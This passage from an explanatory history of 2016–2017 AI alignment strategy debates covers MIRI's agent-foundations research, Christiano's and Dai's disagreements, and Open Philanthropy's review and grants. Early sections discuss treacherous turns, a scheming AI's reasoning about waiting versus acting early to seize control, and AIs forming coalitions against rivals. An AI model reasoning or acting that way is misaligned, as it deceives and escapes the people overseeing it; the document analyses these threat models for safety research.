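Taylor thought the two programmes might fit together. Theorists could look for a method of finding good general rules without worrying about how long it took to run, and Christiano's training process could then distil it into something fast enough to use. She described her picture of this as vague. If she was right, Christiano's programme would need some theory before the AI could take over the work, and he and MIRI would mainly be disagreeing about which theory it needed.

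## Which problems might not wait?

If Taylor was right, people needed at least one piece of theory before AI could take over the rest. Other participants asked what else might need to be done early. Some doubted that people who deferred the work would find out in time that they needed it. Others doubted that a careful project would last long enough to return to it. Dai pressed these doubts hardest. He was more pessimistic than Christiano about deferring the work, and more pessimistic than MIRI about finishing it in advance.

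### Would early failures give a warning?

Dewey's fallback depended on researchers learning from early failures what they had missed. He thought some informative failures would probably come before systems were powerful enough to do enormous damage.

He was fairly sure that some failures would never appear in early systems, in particular what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. He was also unsure how researchers who gave no thought to advanced AI would react to the failures that did appear early, which is partly why he thought it so valuable to get more researchers thinking about it.

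A commenter on his post pointed out that an AI could pass its early tests without deceiving anyone and still go wrong later. It may be easier to give an AI goals that match people's in familiar circumstances than in all circumstances, and a very powerful AI can create circumstances nobody has seen. This problem is harder to deal with than a treacherous turn, because people looking for signs of deceit would find none.

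Another commenter replied that waiting is sometimes too risky for a scheming AI. If many AIs are improving at about the same speed, a misaligned one may expect a rival to win first, so its best chance may be to act early at poor odds, which would expose it. The commenter also suggested explaining this to AIs, so that misaligned ones would try too soon and people would catch them. But this reasoning works only if the AI's ambitions are modest. An AI might see a one in a billion chance of eventually taking control, and value that control 100 billion times as much as anything it could get by acting now. It would then expect to gain 100 times as much by waiting. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so an AI that always wants more resources could have values like these. Competition might expose some misaligned systems, but a period without such attempts would not show that there were no others.

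Christiano thought people could do better than watch for bad behaviour. He saw no "magical" reason to distrust powerful AI, only particular reasons, and thought people could relax about a system if none of them applied. In his view, an informal analysis could be enough if people kept track of what the system was optimising and ruled out the possibility that it had optimised the evidence itself.

Another participant asked Christiano whether he could imagine such a system without a mathematical theory to show why it was safe. The participant argued that nobody can predict a superintelligence's particular actions, so people would have to know in the abstract that none of them would be harmful. The participant allowed one exception, an AI run entirely in encrypted form with the key kept far away, which people could reasonably call safe without any theory of intelligence. But an AI that isolated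 could hardly protect anyone from other AIs. Christiano's example was a system that is intelligent only because it imitates people. The participant objected that it would be merely human, and Christiano admitted that nobody yet knew how to build one, let alone a competitive one.

The lack of warning mainly weakens the case for developing the theory later, because people would not know when to start. It also makes delegating the theory to AI riskier, since the systems doing the research might have hidden faults. It matters less to someone who thinks other methods will always be enough, but that person needs some other reason to believe the methods are still working.

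### Sudden and gradual progress

A warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. One commenter thought a sudden jump in capability would strengthen the case for HRAD because developers would get only one attempt, and doubted that a less principled approach would get all the fundamentals right.

Dewey was not convinced that HRAD was the more principled approach. He thought the approaches differed in which parts of a system's behaviour people specify by hand and which parts it learns. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would "actually expose us to more risk". HRAD relies on researchers to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. A system that learns from people could pick up the rules of thumb and sanity checks they use when they aren't sure which theory is right. Dewey also wanted it to recognise unfamiliar situations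 and consult people before acting in them.

This is a good reply to the claim that a formal specification is automatically safer. If there is only one attempt, a wrong axiom could be as disastrous as a fault in training. But the habit of consulting people would also have to work the first time, at a level of capability where nobody had tested it.

A jump also removes the period in which people were going to do the deferred work. This is a severe problem if the researchers are human, because they might need decades. Delegating the work to AI could take less time, because many fast systems might do years of research in weeks, but it still requires some time between the first AI that can do the research and the first AI that is dangerous without it.

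If advanced AI might come soon, people have a reason to hurry, but Dewey thought an early arrival would also make HRAD less likely to help. He expected that such AI would probably resemble the machine learning of 2017, and he considered HRAD especially unlikely to apply to systems of that kind.

### Can a careful project keep up?

Dai objected to learning from people on competitive grounds. An overseer might disapprove of a powerful technique because it is opaque and possibly dangerous, while another developer, with no overseer or one who doesn't care, lets its AI use whatever works. Dai asked how the first AI could keep up. He thought HRAD might at least offer a way to avoid this problem, by drawing mainstream research away from opaque designs altogether.

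One commenter thought both programmes might achieve something like this but that neither was at all likely to. MIRI hoped deep insights would produce AI that was simply better, and Christiano hoped safety would reduce performance very little. The commenter expected the loss to be dauntingly large in practice, so that a safe project could compete only if it was already ahead. The main comment, apparently by Krueger, made the same complaint about HRAD and concluded that global coordination was crucial.

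Christiano agreed that safety would take extra work, but he didn't see why people were so sure that it would take a lot. An aligned system might take 1,000 per cent more work to build, or 10 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. He was mainly interested in how the extra work grows with the size of the project. If it grows in proportion, the overhead stays at the same percentage. If it grows only with the square root, for example, a project 100 times larger needs ten times as much safety work, and an overhead of 10 per cent falls to 1 per cent. He guessed that the extra work would grow more slowly than the project, but considered both possibilities quite plausible.

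Christiano also saw a possible counterexample to his own view. An AI could translate a text by modeling how a person judges translations, then searching for the version with the highest predicted rating. He thought it might be impossible to turn this kind of algorithm into an aligned one that worked equally well. If so, it would be impossible to achieve his most ambitious goal, a general recipe for aligning whatever AI technology other people invented.

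Dai expected efficient aligned AIs to take longer to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. An AI with a human controller, or with a complicated process for working out human values, has more parts than one that maximises the number of paperclips. People have to design, maintain and defend all those parts, and keep them working through every new version. He thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly could exist, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build them.

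Taylor replied that a record of failure would be informative. If researchers spent ten years making aligned versions of various algorithms, and each version was weaker because it left out some source of power, they would have found something close to a fundamental obstacle. Dai doubted that this would persuade anyone to slow down, because developers would assume that some other safe design existed. Christiano thought it would be enough to show that a particular line of research was dangerous, since people could then choose another line or agree on other precautions.

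Competition is a problem for anyone who says the theory is never needed, because the alternative has to be efficient as well as safe. It is also a problem for delegation, since a competitor might overtake the careful project before its AI finished the theory. But it is at least as serious for MIRI's plan. A project that spends five extra years on theory before building anything needs a lead of about five years, or an agreement that makes the others wait. According to Taylor, Soares expected success to depend on a substantial lead, which might come from better algorithms or better coordination. The objection therefore supports coordination more than it settles whether theory should come first.

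### Philosophical questions with a deadline

Dai's most distinctive worry was that AI systems would face philosophical questions before anyone was ready to answer them. In a comment on Taylor's post about the disagreement, he wrote that people knew essentially nothing about how philosophical progress happens. Where nobody can check an idea by experiment or proof, people's views tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion. Yet to work out what they really value, people would have to settle questions about consciousness and the ethics of creating new people. Dai thought that even after someone found a promising approach, which nobody had, it would probably take many decades to understand philosophy well enough to build a reliable process for settling such questions.

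Dai thought both Christiano and MIRI were too optimistic. In 2012 Christiano had imagined a person reflecting in a fairly benign simulated environment. In his later proposals, as Dai read them, people would have to deal with possibly manipulative messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure. MIRI had long discussed coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and then act on it. Dai believed MIRI considered this hard but achievable.

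One participant urged people not to attempt coherent extrapolated volition with the first AI smarter than a human, but to build the weakest AI that could stabilise the world and then take their time. Taylor added that Yudkowsky had come to prefer an AI with limited tasks for the first system, and that she thought Soares had too. Dai answered that he might then disagree with MIRI on this point much less than he had thought. MIRI therefore wanted a theory of agents before capable AI, but would defer much of the philosophy of human values until after a pivotal act.

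#### A hundred years in a box

Taylor tested Dai's worry with a thought experiment. An AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, gains as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years asks them what to do next. They don't have to know their final values by then, because they can answer some questions and put off the rest for another century. Taylor asked whether building this AI would require solving any philosophical problems, and whether it would be much less efficient than a paperclip maximiser.

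Dai thought 10,000 of the wisest people might give a reasonable answer. But everyone left outside would put their resources into rival projects, so the AI would start with only a small share of the world's power. Other AIs would try to get a manipulative message into the box and would need to succeed only once, perhaps with technology that nobody foresaw when defining "secure". Unlike an AI, the people in the box can't copy themselves, compare the copies and spread them through space.

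Christiano thought the people in the box had an easier job than Dai supposed. Even one person thinking for a day would do, as long as they could become somewhat wiser without losing their values. The group could gradually enlarge the box to something like a small city, then a small country. He thought guarding it would be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, since the AI could block all messages to it. The people might also eventually run as software and use the same defences as the AI. The AI would have to understand what it means to keep people safe and leave them in control, but it would not have to solve philosophy.

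Dai set a higher standard. The group had to be able to solve every important philosophical problem eventually, including ones much harder than those it started with. It also had to refrain from using enormous power until it knew how to do so safely. He wondered how many of its members would vote to stay in the box for a second century.

#### Merging with other AIs

Dai also doubted that the AI outside would be free to wait. He expected AIs to form coalitions and merge into single systems with combined values, because this would avoid duplicated work and conflict. An AI that couldn't merge safely might have to alter itself badly or lose to the coalitions. Its designers could solve the philosophical problems of merging in advance, or teach the AI to do philosophy well enough to solve them, but Dai thought both would be extremely difficult.

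Christiano suggested a simple deal. Two AIs, A and B, with equal influence create a powerful agent that gains control of resources for them, then flip a coin to decide which of them directs it. Dai replied that the coin is unfair if they feel differently about risk. Suppose each has 50 units of resources, and after the flip the winner has 99 and the loser has 1. If A values resources in proportion to their amount, it loses nothing by gambling. If B's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, the gamble is worth only as much to B as

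$$\sqrt{99\times 1}\approx 10$$

units for certain, so B gives up four-fifths of what it had. An AI that accepted only this kind of deal might also be easy to exploit, or might lose the race to form coalitions.

Christiano thought the default was already like a coin flip, because an AI that doesn't mind risk can keep making large bets until it has either lost everything or can win a war. He thought laws that stopped such bets could also stop dangerous coalitions. Dai gave a case that this argument doesn't cover, in which three AIs each control a third of the universe. Each is safe from either of the others alone, but two together can destroy the third.

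Christiano didn't think such cases raised the expected losses much. He observed that he wanted evidence that a particular problem would do enough damage to be worth working on, whereas Dai wanted a reason to believe that no such problem would do that much damage. This explains much of their disagreement. Christiano could answer each example and still leave Dai unconvinced, because Dai's main claim was that nobody could list the examples in advance. Another example was self-improvement. If rival AIs adopt new components that don't fit an aligned AI's method of control, the aligned AI has to decide whether to adopt them too.

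#### The comparison with destructive technologies

Christiano compared these problems to dangerous inventions. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he conceded that solving AI control is just "delaying the inevitable" need for global coordination, but he still thought it was very valuable. If humanity later invents something that anyone could use to destroy the world, only strong coordination will prevent disaster, however well people have aligned their AI. He thought the same coordination could stop people from acting on bad answers to philosophical questions.

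He used a rough model to show how much this matters. Let $P_1$ be the probability that humanity coordinates well enough before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without alignment. Let $P_2$ be the probability that it does so before the next danger after that. If there is no later danger, solving alignment saves the future in every case where coordination would have come too late for AI, so it is worth $1-P_1$. If there is one, solving alignment helps only when coordination comes between the two, and is worth $P_2-P_1$. The later danger therefore multiplies the value of alignment work by

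$$\frac{P_2-P_1}{1-P_1},$$

which is the chance that humanity coordinates in time for the later danger, given that it hadn't done so in time for AI. Christiano thought this chance was at least one half, so Dai's argument could reduce the value of alignment work by at most a factor of two. He expected the real reduction to be much smaller, because destructive technologies would require coordination anyway.

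With $P_1=0.2$ and $P_2=0.6$, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is half. But with $P_2=0.3$ it falls to 0.1, an eighth of the original. So the estimate depends almost entirely on the figure of one half, which Dai thought was really high. As he understood it, Christiano had argued only that AI could help with coordination as much as it helped to create destructive technology, which doesn't give a probability.

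Dai also rejected the comparison. He argued that nearly all AIs, aligned or not, would want to prevent the destruction of the world, but that unaligned AIs would have no reason to join an agreement to wait. If aligned AIs have to pause while slow humans think about how to merge or self-improve, unaligned AIs can use the pause to get ahead. Someone replied that unaligned AIs might not have simple goals either, and might have to think hard about their own values. That could reduce their advantage, but nobody in the exchange showed that it would remove it.

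Dai's argument most weakens the hope that people can finish the philosophy later, because other AIs may force a decision first. It is less of a problem for delegating the philosophy to AIs if early systems are good at it and people can tell that they are. A later essay, *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, proposes working on this directly. Its most ambitious suggestion is to prepare AIs broadly for reasoning about complex, high-stakes philosophical topics. A more tractable one is to improve their reasoning on selected topics such as decision theory, and a possible last resort is to steer them towards particular views.

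The argument gives HRAD little support, though. If nobody can predict which philosophical problems will be urgent, MIRI can't solve them all in advance any more than Christiano can postpone them all. Dai wanted both sides to continue while people also looked for ways to reduce the danger without depending on the same unlikely conditions. Christiano agreed that work on coordination was promising, but still thought AI control was probably more valuable for him to work on.

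### Errors passed from one AI to the next

Small errors may also compound if the work is delegated through many generations of AI. Christiano relied on each generation to correct the drift it inherited. If each generation adds one unit of drift and then removes a fifth of the total, the drift levels off at four units, whereas without correction it would reach 100 units after 100 generations.

This works only if the systems can tell which way to correct, and a participant in the discussion under Taylor's post argued that they may not be able to. Suppose an AI has a rough model of people that can imitate a day of their thinking, and uses many such days to work out what they value. The participant thought it would arrive at different values from those real people would reach in ten years, rather than just being worse at finding the same ones. Later generations could then correct very accurately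 towards the wrong values. The comment apparently by Krueger questioned amplifying people at all, since humans may be fairly safe because of their limited computing power rather than their way of thinking. If so, more power could make even a faithful copy dangerous.

Errors of this kind matter to anyone who expects a long series of AIs to develop the theory, or who expects learned methods to stay reliable through such a series without the theory. They don't matter to someone who expects human researchers to develop it. HRAD might help with part of the problem, since a theory of Vingean reflection could help an AI pass on its goals accurately, but it would not show whether those goals were the right ones.

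The participant proposed keeping real people, or very accurate copies of them, working on the question for as long as it took, with an AI of limited scope to protect them from outside dangers. The AI would have to let them reach conclusions it considered mistaken, because otherwise its own rough idea of their values would determine the outcome. But such an AI might not stop them if they decided to build something dangerous.

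## What did Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research find?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, but few people outside MIRI had the background to judge its research. Open Philanthropy therefore organised a review of recent work on the agent foundations agenda. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but instead gave $500,000 for one year.

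### Who reviewed what

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, led the investigation, and Dewey did much of the work of reviewing MIRI's research. MIRI sent them five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, both to learn what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Christiano, who was one of the reviewers. All five belonged to HRAD. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

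Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of the four written papers had two of these advisers as reviewers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Three papers had two outside reviewers each, and the fourth had only one because qualified people were hard to find. These assignments add up to seven, although Open Philanthropy counted eight outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. No outsider reviewed it, but Christiano and Dewey heard a presentation and wrote reviews.

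The outside reviewers judged how original and difficult each paper was, and how much it added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers also judged whether the work would make AI safer. The outside reviewers' opinions are therefore evidence about MIRI's progress, but they are little evidence about whether HRAD could be deferred.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

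### An impressive paper on a doubtful problem

The best-received paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, addressed the problem of a program that has to approve its own successors. It used HOL, a logic in which computers check mathematical proofs. As in the chain of ever weaker theories, each level needs a stronger assumption than the level below, in this case about how many very large infinite sets exist. Assuming $n+1$ of these sets, one can prove in HOL that whatever a copy of HOL proves by assuming $n$ of them is true. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that produces the necessary proofs automatically.

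The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such a tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like this immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied the method to a self-updating program, and apparently had not built the proof checker running inside HOL that such a program would need.

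One adviser thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected advanced AI to reason mainly by rules of thumb. They thought AI based on theorem proving would probably take much longer, if it arrived at all, and that there would be easier ways around the problem, such as starting with a long enough chain of theories.

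Another adviser agreed with Christiano that an AI could probably judge its own reliability from evidence, as people do, but saw room for legitimate disagreement. The adviser thought that anyone who considered the question settled had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument, and rated the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

Soares replied that if rules of thumb approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work very well either. He also wrote that there were plenty of good reasons to think the problem might not need solving right now, but that AI's reliance on rules of thumb was not one of them. This was a considerable concession to those who favoured waiting, since he was arguing only that the problem was real, not that it had to come first.

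### Two papers that reviewers disliked

*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them. For example, if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone knows which is false. An outside reviewer objected that the method's running time is doubly exponential. A calculation that takes $2^{2^n}$ steps needs about four billion steps when $n$ is 5 and more than $10^{300}$ when $n$ is 10. The reviewer also suspected that someone who stopped the calculation early could not tell how good the current estimate was.

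Soares answered that MIRI had started from uncomputable ideals such as Solomonoff induction and was not looking for practical algorithms, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable". This is a reasonable defence of the paper as theory, but it does not help an engineer who has to act on an estimate today.

An adviser raised a more direct objection about safety. The paper's standard guarantees that a system will eventually detect certain patterns, but until then the system may assign full confidence to something it has not proved, as long as more computation would correct the error. Another system might miss the patterns and still be perfectly safe because it represents its uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular method for training AI by reward. Researchers understood that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations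 are, and they developed double Q-learning to correct this.

Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI. The example supports waiting, since people found a fault in a method already in use and repaired it. However, the repair also improved performance, so researchers had an ordinary reason to make it. They might put less effort into fixing a fault that made a system dangerous without making it perform worse.

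The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, is about predicting the results of computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. If the $n$th answer takes $2^n$ steps, a learner has seen only about 20 answers after a million steps. With delays like these, no method can always match the best available predictor. The paper instead gives an algorithm that eventually does as well as a predictor assumed to be the best possible.

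One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares called this review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. The other reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus perhaps a month or two to write a correct argument. This reviewer also found several problems in the proofs. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

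That reviewer also asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which averages the predictors and gives more weight to those that have done well. Soares replied that this method fails on an example the paper constructs. Either the reviewer missed the example's significance or the paper did not explain it well enough.

Soares didn't find either paper compelling by itself. He found it interesting that the simple ways of respecting logical relations and the simple ways of learning from patterns did not work together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, the one result that no outside reviewer saw, so the reviewers were in effect judging two preliminary steps without knowing where they led. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, but was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps.

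### The findings and the grant

Open Philanthropy's advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solving them could help but would be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly.

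MIRI could accept much of this last judgement and draw a bleaker conclusion, since it thinks people will have great trouble aligning opaque systems if they arrive before the theory does. The advisers' agreement is therefore evidence against HRAD as a solution to that problem, but it doesn't show that any other solution will work.

On progress, Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. Reviews of the remaining paper, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, were very mixed. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

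Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called this comparison "bemusingly unfair". He found it plausible that the output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but thought the wording implied a much lower standard. He also valued the work of stating a vague problem precisely, even though the problem may not be technically hard to solve after that. He thought it was easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one.

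Steinhardt replied that reviewers had cared about the foundations too. One had asked why MIRI's conditions on probabilities were the right ones, and another had doubted that its model of delayed answers fitted the problem that motivated it. Steinhardt didn't think anyone could judge a definition separately from the theory built on it. Cotton-Barratt conceded that he "hadn't quite done [his] homework" here. He came to see the remaining difference as one of trust. MIRI might be doing useful work and explaining it badly, or it might not be building anything useful, and he gave it more benefit of the doubt than Open Philanthropy did.

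Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, argued in the same discussion that AI safety had no agreed foundations yet, so even good research could take years to become clear to others. Cotton-Barratt mostly agreed, but he suspected MIRI put too little effort into explaining why it had chosen its starting points. If the true reason for an assumption was a slightly incoherent intuition, he wanted MIRI to write that down so others could examine it.

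Because of its doubts about the research, Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The $500,000 it chose was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, partly because it was unsure of its own review. MIRI had worked on these risks for many years while few others did, and if its research was better than it looked, ordinary funders were unlikely to support it. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers in the field and more variety in their approaches. It thought MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard methods, and that it was useful for some people to look for ways those methods could fail. MIRI might also improve, since it had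 just started its machine-learning programme.

Other reasons for supporting MIRI had little to do with its current research. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review. However, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

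The grant is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy thought HRAD was urgent. A funder confident that the theory could wait might still have made the grant for the other reasons.

### Could the reviewers have been impressed?

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' reactions, warning that he had not thought about them very hard:

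| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Actual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | One outside review, strongly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two outside reviews, neither much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two outside reviews, both largely negative |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, unpublished |

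He was right about the general tone but missed the praise for Fallenstein and Kumar. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect, and one reviewer nearly did.

MIRI told Open Philanthropy that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that is true, the poor reviews are weak evidence that MIRI hadn't made progress. Suppose someone initially gives a 50 per cent probability that *Inductive Coherence* was real progress. Soares believed it was, but still gave an 80 per cent chance that a reviewer would think it less than good. If a paper that made no progress had a 95 per cent chance of such a review, then getting one would lower the probability of progress only to about 46 per cent. If good work had only a 40 per cent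 chance of such a review, the probability would fall to about 30 per cent.

The Fallenstein and Kumar review shows that an outsider could recognise difficult work by MIRI. But Yudkowsky had said before the reviews that he expected the most useful ideas to look simple, and nobody tested whether the reviewers could recognise those. MIRI's prediction also gives a funder little reassurance, because if qualified outsiders can't tell good work from bad, the review gives the funder no more reason to believe in the work.

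Open Philanthropy knew about the prediction but saw no convincing alternative to paper reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having. Soares wrote that October that a summary Dewey made partway through the process had revealed many misunderstandings in those conversations, and he blamed himself for not checking sooner. He had also tried to warn Open Philanthropy that the chosen papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work. Its staff apparently took him to mean only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, and MIRI was surprised when Open Philanthropy gave significant weight to the advisers' reviews in its decision.

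A critic of MIRI found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, given the time Dewey had spent and that he and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. The critic added that if MIRI couldn't convince someone like Dewey, it was unlikely to win over the wider AI community. This is a serious problem for MIRI's strategy of changing how other people built AI.

Other papers might have made a better impression. Soares had estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that a paper on agents that have to predict one another would get a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because the paper didn't meet its other criteria. The selection also favoured newer staff, so the comparison with a graduate student applies only to the sample of MIRI's work that was reviewed.

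### Who was qualified to judge?

In 2017 Dai objected that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, and so might share a blind spot. He also noted that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted advisers who were similarly likely to be critical when it later considered a grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked.

One adviser, apparently Steinhardt, replied that he was quite critical of deep learning himself. He couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out with MIRI's approach. He agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy, but he wasn't sure that adding HRAD researchers as advisers was the right solution.

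Dai then named several other people who knew MIRI's work, including Kosoy and Demski. But Kosoy had written one of the papers under review and Demski had co-written another, so neither could have judged the whole set independently. Dai was right that the advisers shared a perspective, but a panel of HRAD researchers would have shared one too, and few people without a stake in the subject knew it well.

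Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better and have a better sense of how MIRI's research could help. If so, the other reviewers may have underrated the research. But he had also collaborated with MIRI and may have come to share some of its tastes. Despite his relative optimism, he did not think the theory had to come first.

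## How did Daniel Dewey reach his 10 percent estimate, and why did funding still rise?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy promised to write more about its doubts. Dewey did so in July 2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, where he put the chance that HRAD would be very helpful at around 10 per cent. In October Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier amount.

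Dewey gave four main figures, and put question marks after the 25 and the 75:

- 25 per cent that HRAD will apply to advanced AI systems.
- 20 per cent that a mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time anyone can build advanced AI, if researchers do little other alignment work.
- 75 per cent that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD.
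- 10 per cent that HRAD would be very helpful once that other research is in the picture.

He thought the last figure was the one that should guide decisions.

Dewey's main doubt was whether anyone could use the theory. He reached his 20 per cent chance that HRAD would help by combining his doubts about whether it would apply with its shortage of supporters. That figure already includes the 25 per cent chance that HRAD would apply, so multiplying the two would count the same doubt twice. If HRAD can help only by applying, the figures imply an 80 per cent chance (0.20/0.25) that it would help if it did apply.

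The 10 per cent estimate also applies only if researchers finish the theory. Someone who gave them a one in three chance of finishing in time would put the overall chance at about 3 per cent.

Dewey did not claim much precision. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disputed parts of his draft, sometimes contradicting one another, and he thought he had very likely got something wrong, though he did not know what. He published anyway because he expected he could keep revising for a long time, and until he published, only a small circle of people could correct him.

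### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey described HRAD as an attempt to find axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He looked for cases where such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or design a system that avoided one, and found none. He thought the most likely explanation was that the approach wasn't very promising, although perhaps nobody had tried hard enough.

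AIXI and Solomonoff induction were Dewey's strongest examples, since they closely resemble what HRAD researchers are trying to produce. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He could imagine a theory of logical uncertainty inspiring people in the same way, but MIRI claimed it would do much more than that. Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combines ideas the field already used, such as penalties for complexity and search through a tree of moves, so people who knew those ideas learned little from seeing them combined.

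Soares's example of useful theory was Bayesian probability, which people use to justify methods in machine learning. This seems to me a partial counterexample to Dewey's claim, because probability theory is a set of axioms for one aspect of reasoning, though it is far from a complete description of an AI system. Soares wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed or had misunderstood each other.

Dewey also thought it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading AI systems of 2017 to a complete set of axioms, and attempts had generally taught researchers less than other theory and experiments had. A complete theory might need so much computation that engineers could only approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive, though he had gathered no evidence on that point. Finally, the theory's concepts might not suit the system. For example,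 a neural network that learns to predict its next input could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might not explain how the network works or why it fails.

A large part of the 25 per cent therefore came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the machine learning of 2017. Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about that. He thought his estimate was most likely to rise if someone tried applying a complete description to an existing system.

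One commenter complained that HRAD researchers had no way to learn from experiments, and promised to pay more attention once a theory paper proposed an experiment that could disprove its theory. Dewey thought HRAD researchers could get more feedback than they were getting. He described AlphaGo as "really all about logical uncertainty" and suggested using HRAD to work out how such systems might fail. Researchers could have tried this practical test without waiting for more advanced AI.

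### Why did so few AI researchers support it?

Dewey expected a very promising approach to have won more strong supporters among AI researchers. He thought a reasonable number of them would recognise good basic science even if its style was unfamiliar, and that they would take more interest in a theory that applied to systems like their own. The opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers was probably his most important evidence. He didn't explain why this evidence lowered his estimate only from 25 per cent to 20. A small reduction makes sense if researchers ignored HRAD mainly because they, too, doubted that it would apply.

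Dewey gave two reasons to doubt that MIRI had simply put people off by working outside universities and writing in an unusual way. First, other topics MIRI had proposed were doing well. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), in Berkeley, were publishing on how to specify values and how to make systems tolerate error, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. Second, the outside reviewers of 2016 had described MIRI's papers thoughtfully and, as far as Dewey could tell, accurately, which he would not expect of people dismissing them for social reasons.

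A commenter, apparently Krueger, gave the AI community's response little weight because MIRI's problems and techniques were not well known there. That is a fair reason not to count the silence of researchers who had never looked at HRAD as evidence, but it doesn't apply to the advisers, who had discussed HRAD at length.

Dewey gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He trusted the work mostly because a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated it and persuaded him, and partly because he knew of no good objections. AI researchers might be neglecting HRAD for the same reasons, but he knew of no comparable group of experts who had examined HRAD and been impressed. The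 commenter, apparently Krueger, suggested another difference, that philosophers were more receptive to new work on decision theory because it was already an established topic in their field.

### Why did the alternative look better?

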